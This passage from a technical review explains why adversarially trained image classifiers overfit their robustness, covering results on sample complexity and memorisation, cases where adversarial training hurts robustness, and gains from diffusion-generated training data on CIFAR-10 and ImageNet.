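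5. To keep that loss below $d$, the learner needs more than about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2 = c^2\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples.

Random noise in a new image interacts with the errors in $w$ in ways that mostly cancel out, but the attack lines up with every error, so the effects add up as in the earlier dot-product argument. A 224×224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so in this model robustness would need seven times as many examples, while clean accuracy would still need only one example.

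Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, every classifier has a robust error close to 50%, because that few examples give only a weak estimate of each entry of $\theta$. If every entry of the estimate is smaller than $\varepsilon$, an attacker can subtract the whole estimate from one class and add it to the other. The two classes then can't be told apart using the examples. The same perturbations work against every learning algorithm, so they transfer in this setting even without neural networks.

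Whether robustness requires more examples depends on the data, though. In a second data model, every pixel is either $-1$ or $+1$ and matches its class pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each pixel to $-1$ or $+1$ needs only one, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. The extra examples are needed in this case because the classifier is linear. Adding a thresholding layer helped networks become robust with fewer images on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

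In experiments on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with significantly fewer images than robust accuracy did. This fits the general argument, but a shortage of images can't by itself explain why robustness peaks and then declines, since the number of images stays the same throughout training.

### Robust only around the training images

A network can classify clean images well and still memorise its robustness. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, describe such a classifier explicitly:

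$$f(x) = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } \|x - x_i\| \le \varepsilon \text{ for some training image } x_i \\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary, fragile classifier. The combined classifier gives the right answer everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of each training image, so no attack within that budget succeeds on those images. Elsewhere it is as accurate and as fragile as $f_{\text{clean}}$. The construction requires the two classes to be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so that regions with different labels never overlap.

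This kind of memorisation needs fairly few extra parameters. For $N$ training images with $D$ values each, it adds about $ND$ parameters to the clean classifier, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about 154 million for CIFAR-10. A classifier that is robust on new images may need a number of parameters that grows exponentially with $D$, but that is the worst case, and photographs may be much easier.

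Li and Li also analysed how training could lead to memorisation. In their model, each image has one patch with a class signal of strength $\alpha$, and its other patches contain random noise unique to that image. A two-layer convolutional network goes through three phases:

1. It learns the signal well enough to classify clean images.
2. The attack reduces the signal from $\alpha$ to $\alpha - \varepsilon$, which is almost nothing, so the network has little reason to strengthen its response to the signal.
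3. It lowers the remaining loss by memorising the noise in each training image.

The network provably ends up with almost perfect clean and robust accuracy on its training images, but a robust test error of at least about 50%. The proof allows the attack to change only the signal patch, so the memorised noise stays intact. A real attack could change the noise too.

In their simulation, a network trained on 20 images classified all of them correctly under attack. It classified 98.5% of clean test images correctly, but only 17.5% of attacked ones. The attack budget equalled the signal strength (both were 10), so the attack could erase the signal completely, and no classifier could have done better than guessing on new attacked images. The simulation therefore shows that a network can memorise robustness, but not that it would do so when a robust rule was available.

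On CIFAR-10, making a 34-layer residual network ten times as wide raised its robust training accuracy from 64.19% to 99.57%. Li and Li report that the robust generalisation gap stayed large at first and gradually narrowed in the largest networks.

Memorisation doesn't have to ruin robustness on new images. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) proves that, under conditions such as well-separated classes, some large networks have almost no error on attacked training images and also generalise robustly, but it doesn't show that training would find these networks. In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025) give an upper bound on generalisation error that grows with the perturbation budget and the number of training steps, which fits the success of early stopping. But the bound applies only to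 convex losses, and a deep network's loss is not convex in its weights.

### When adversarial training makes robustness worse

With very little data, adversarial training can even leave a network less robust than ordinary training does. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) proves this for linear classifiers under "directed" attacks, which remove information about the class, for example by covering part of an object, blurring it or darkening it.

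In their model, one coordinate contains the signal, with the two classes a distance $r$ apart, and the others contain noise. The attack can move the signal coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, which shifts the training points towards the boundary. The classifier with the widest margin then weights the signal, relative to the noise, in proportion to $r - 2\varepsilon$. If $r$ is 12 and $\varepsilon$ is 4.5, that relative weight is a quarter of what it would be without the attack. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the points are far apart in the noise directions, so the classifier can use noise to separate them. This is much like Li and Li's third phase, in which the attack leaves so little signal that the network fits noise instead.

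Clarysse and colleagues split robust error into the clean error and the share of images whose predicted class the attack can change. Adversarial training reduced that share but increased the clean error by more. In an experiment on photographs of land and water birds, where the attack changed the lighting on the bird, adversarial training hurt robustness with fewer than 200 training images and improved it with more. ResNet-18 showed the same pattern on small subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attack placed a 2×2 black mask on each image.

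Early stopping did not remove the problem. Using a stronger attack during training made it worse, whereas a stronger attack helps against catastrophic overfitting. The result does not extend to the faint noise used in most of this research, for which adversarial training usually improves robustness considerably.

### Extra and generated images

If the gap comes from having too few images, adding more should narrow it. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 "completely disappears" with 500,000 extra images labelled by a classifier.

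Researchers have since turned to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues used generated images and no outside datasets to reach 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. Their CIFAR-100 network ranks first on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. According to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), all the leaderboard's top models for adversarial robustness use generated data.

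Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, compare results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
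| Vision transformer | 50 million | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Vision transformer, with feature alignment | 50 million | 95.13% | 72.03% |

Feature alignment, their own addition, trains the classifier's internal features to match those of the diffusion model. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, 4 million generated images raised one network's robust accuracy from 49.40% to 54.34%, and alignment raised it to 56.42%.

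The CIFAR-10 gains don't come from data alone. The architectures differ, and the second WideResNet-28-10 trained for six times as many epochs as the first. The comparison covers only test accuracy, so without robust accuracy on the training images, we can't tell how far the generalisation gap has narrowed.

These results complicate Schmidt and colleagues' suggestion that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. The diffusion model learned from CIFAR-10, so its images can't add information about the classes that wasn't in the original data. Yet robust accuracy has risen from 47% to over 70%, which means earlier training methods left useful information in the dataset unused.

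Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They predict that robustness will level off near 90%, based on how it grew with model size, dataset size and image quality. They estimate that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Errors on those images are not overfitting, and more data would not remove them.

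Model size may matter more than the amount of data. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* finds that using ten times as much data reduces attack success by about 3.2% on average, while making the model ten times as large reduces it by about 13.4%. Researchers have also begun to use generated data in adversarial training for language models. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) samples varied adversarial prompts from a diffusion language model and reports substantially better worst-case robustness than existing methods.
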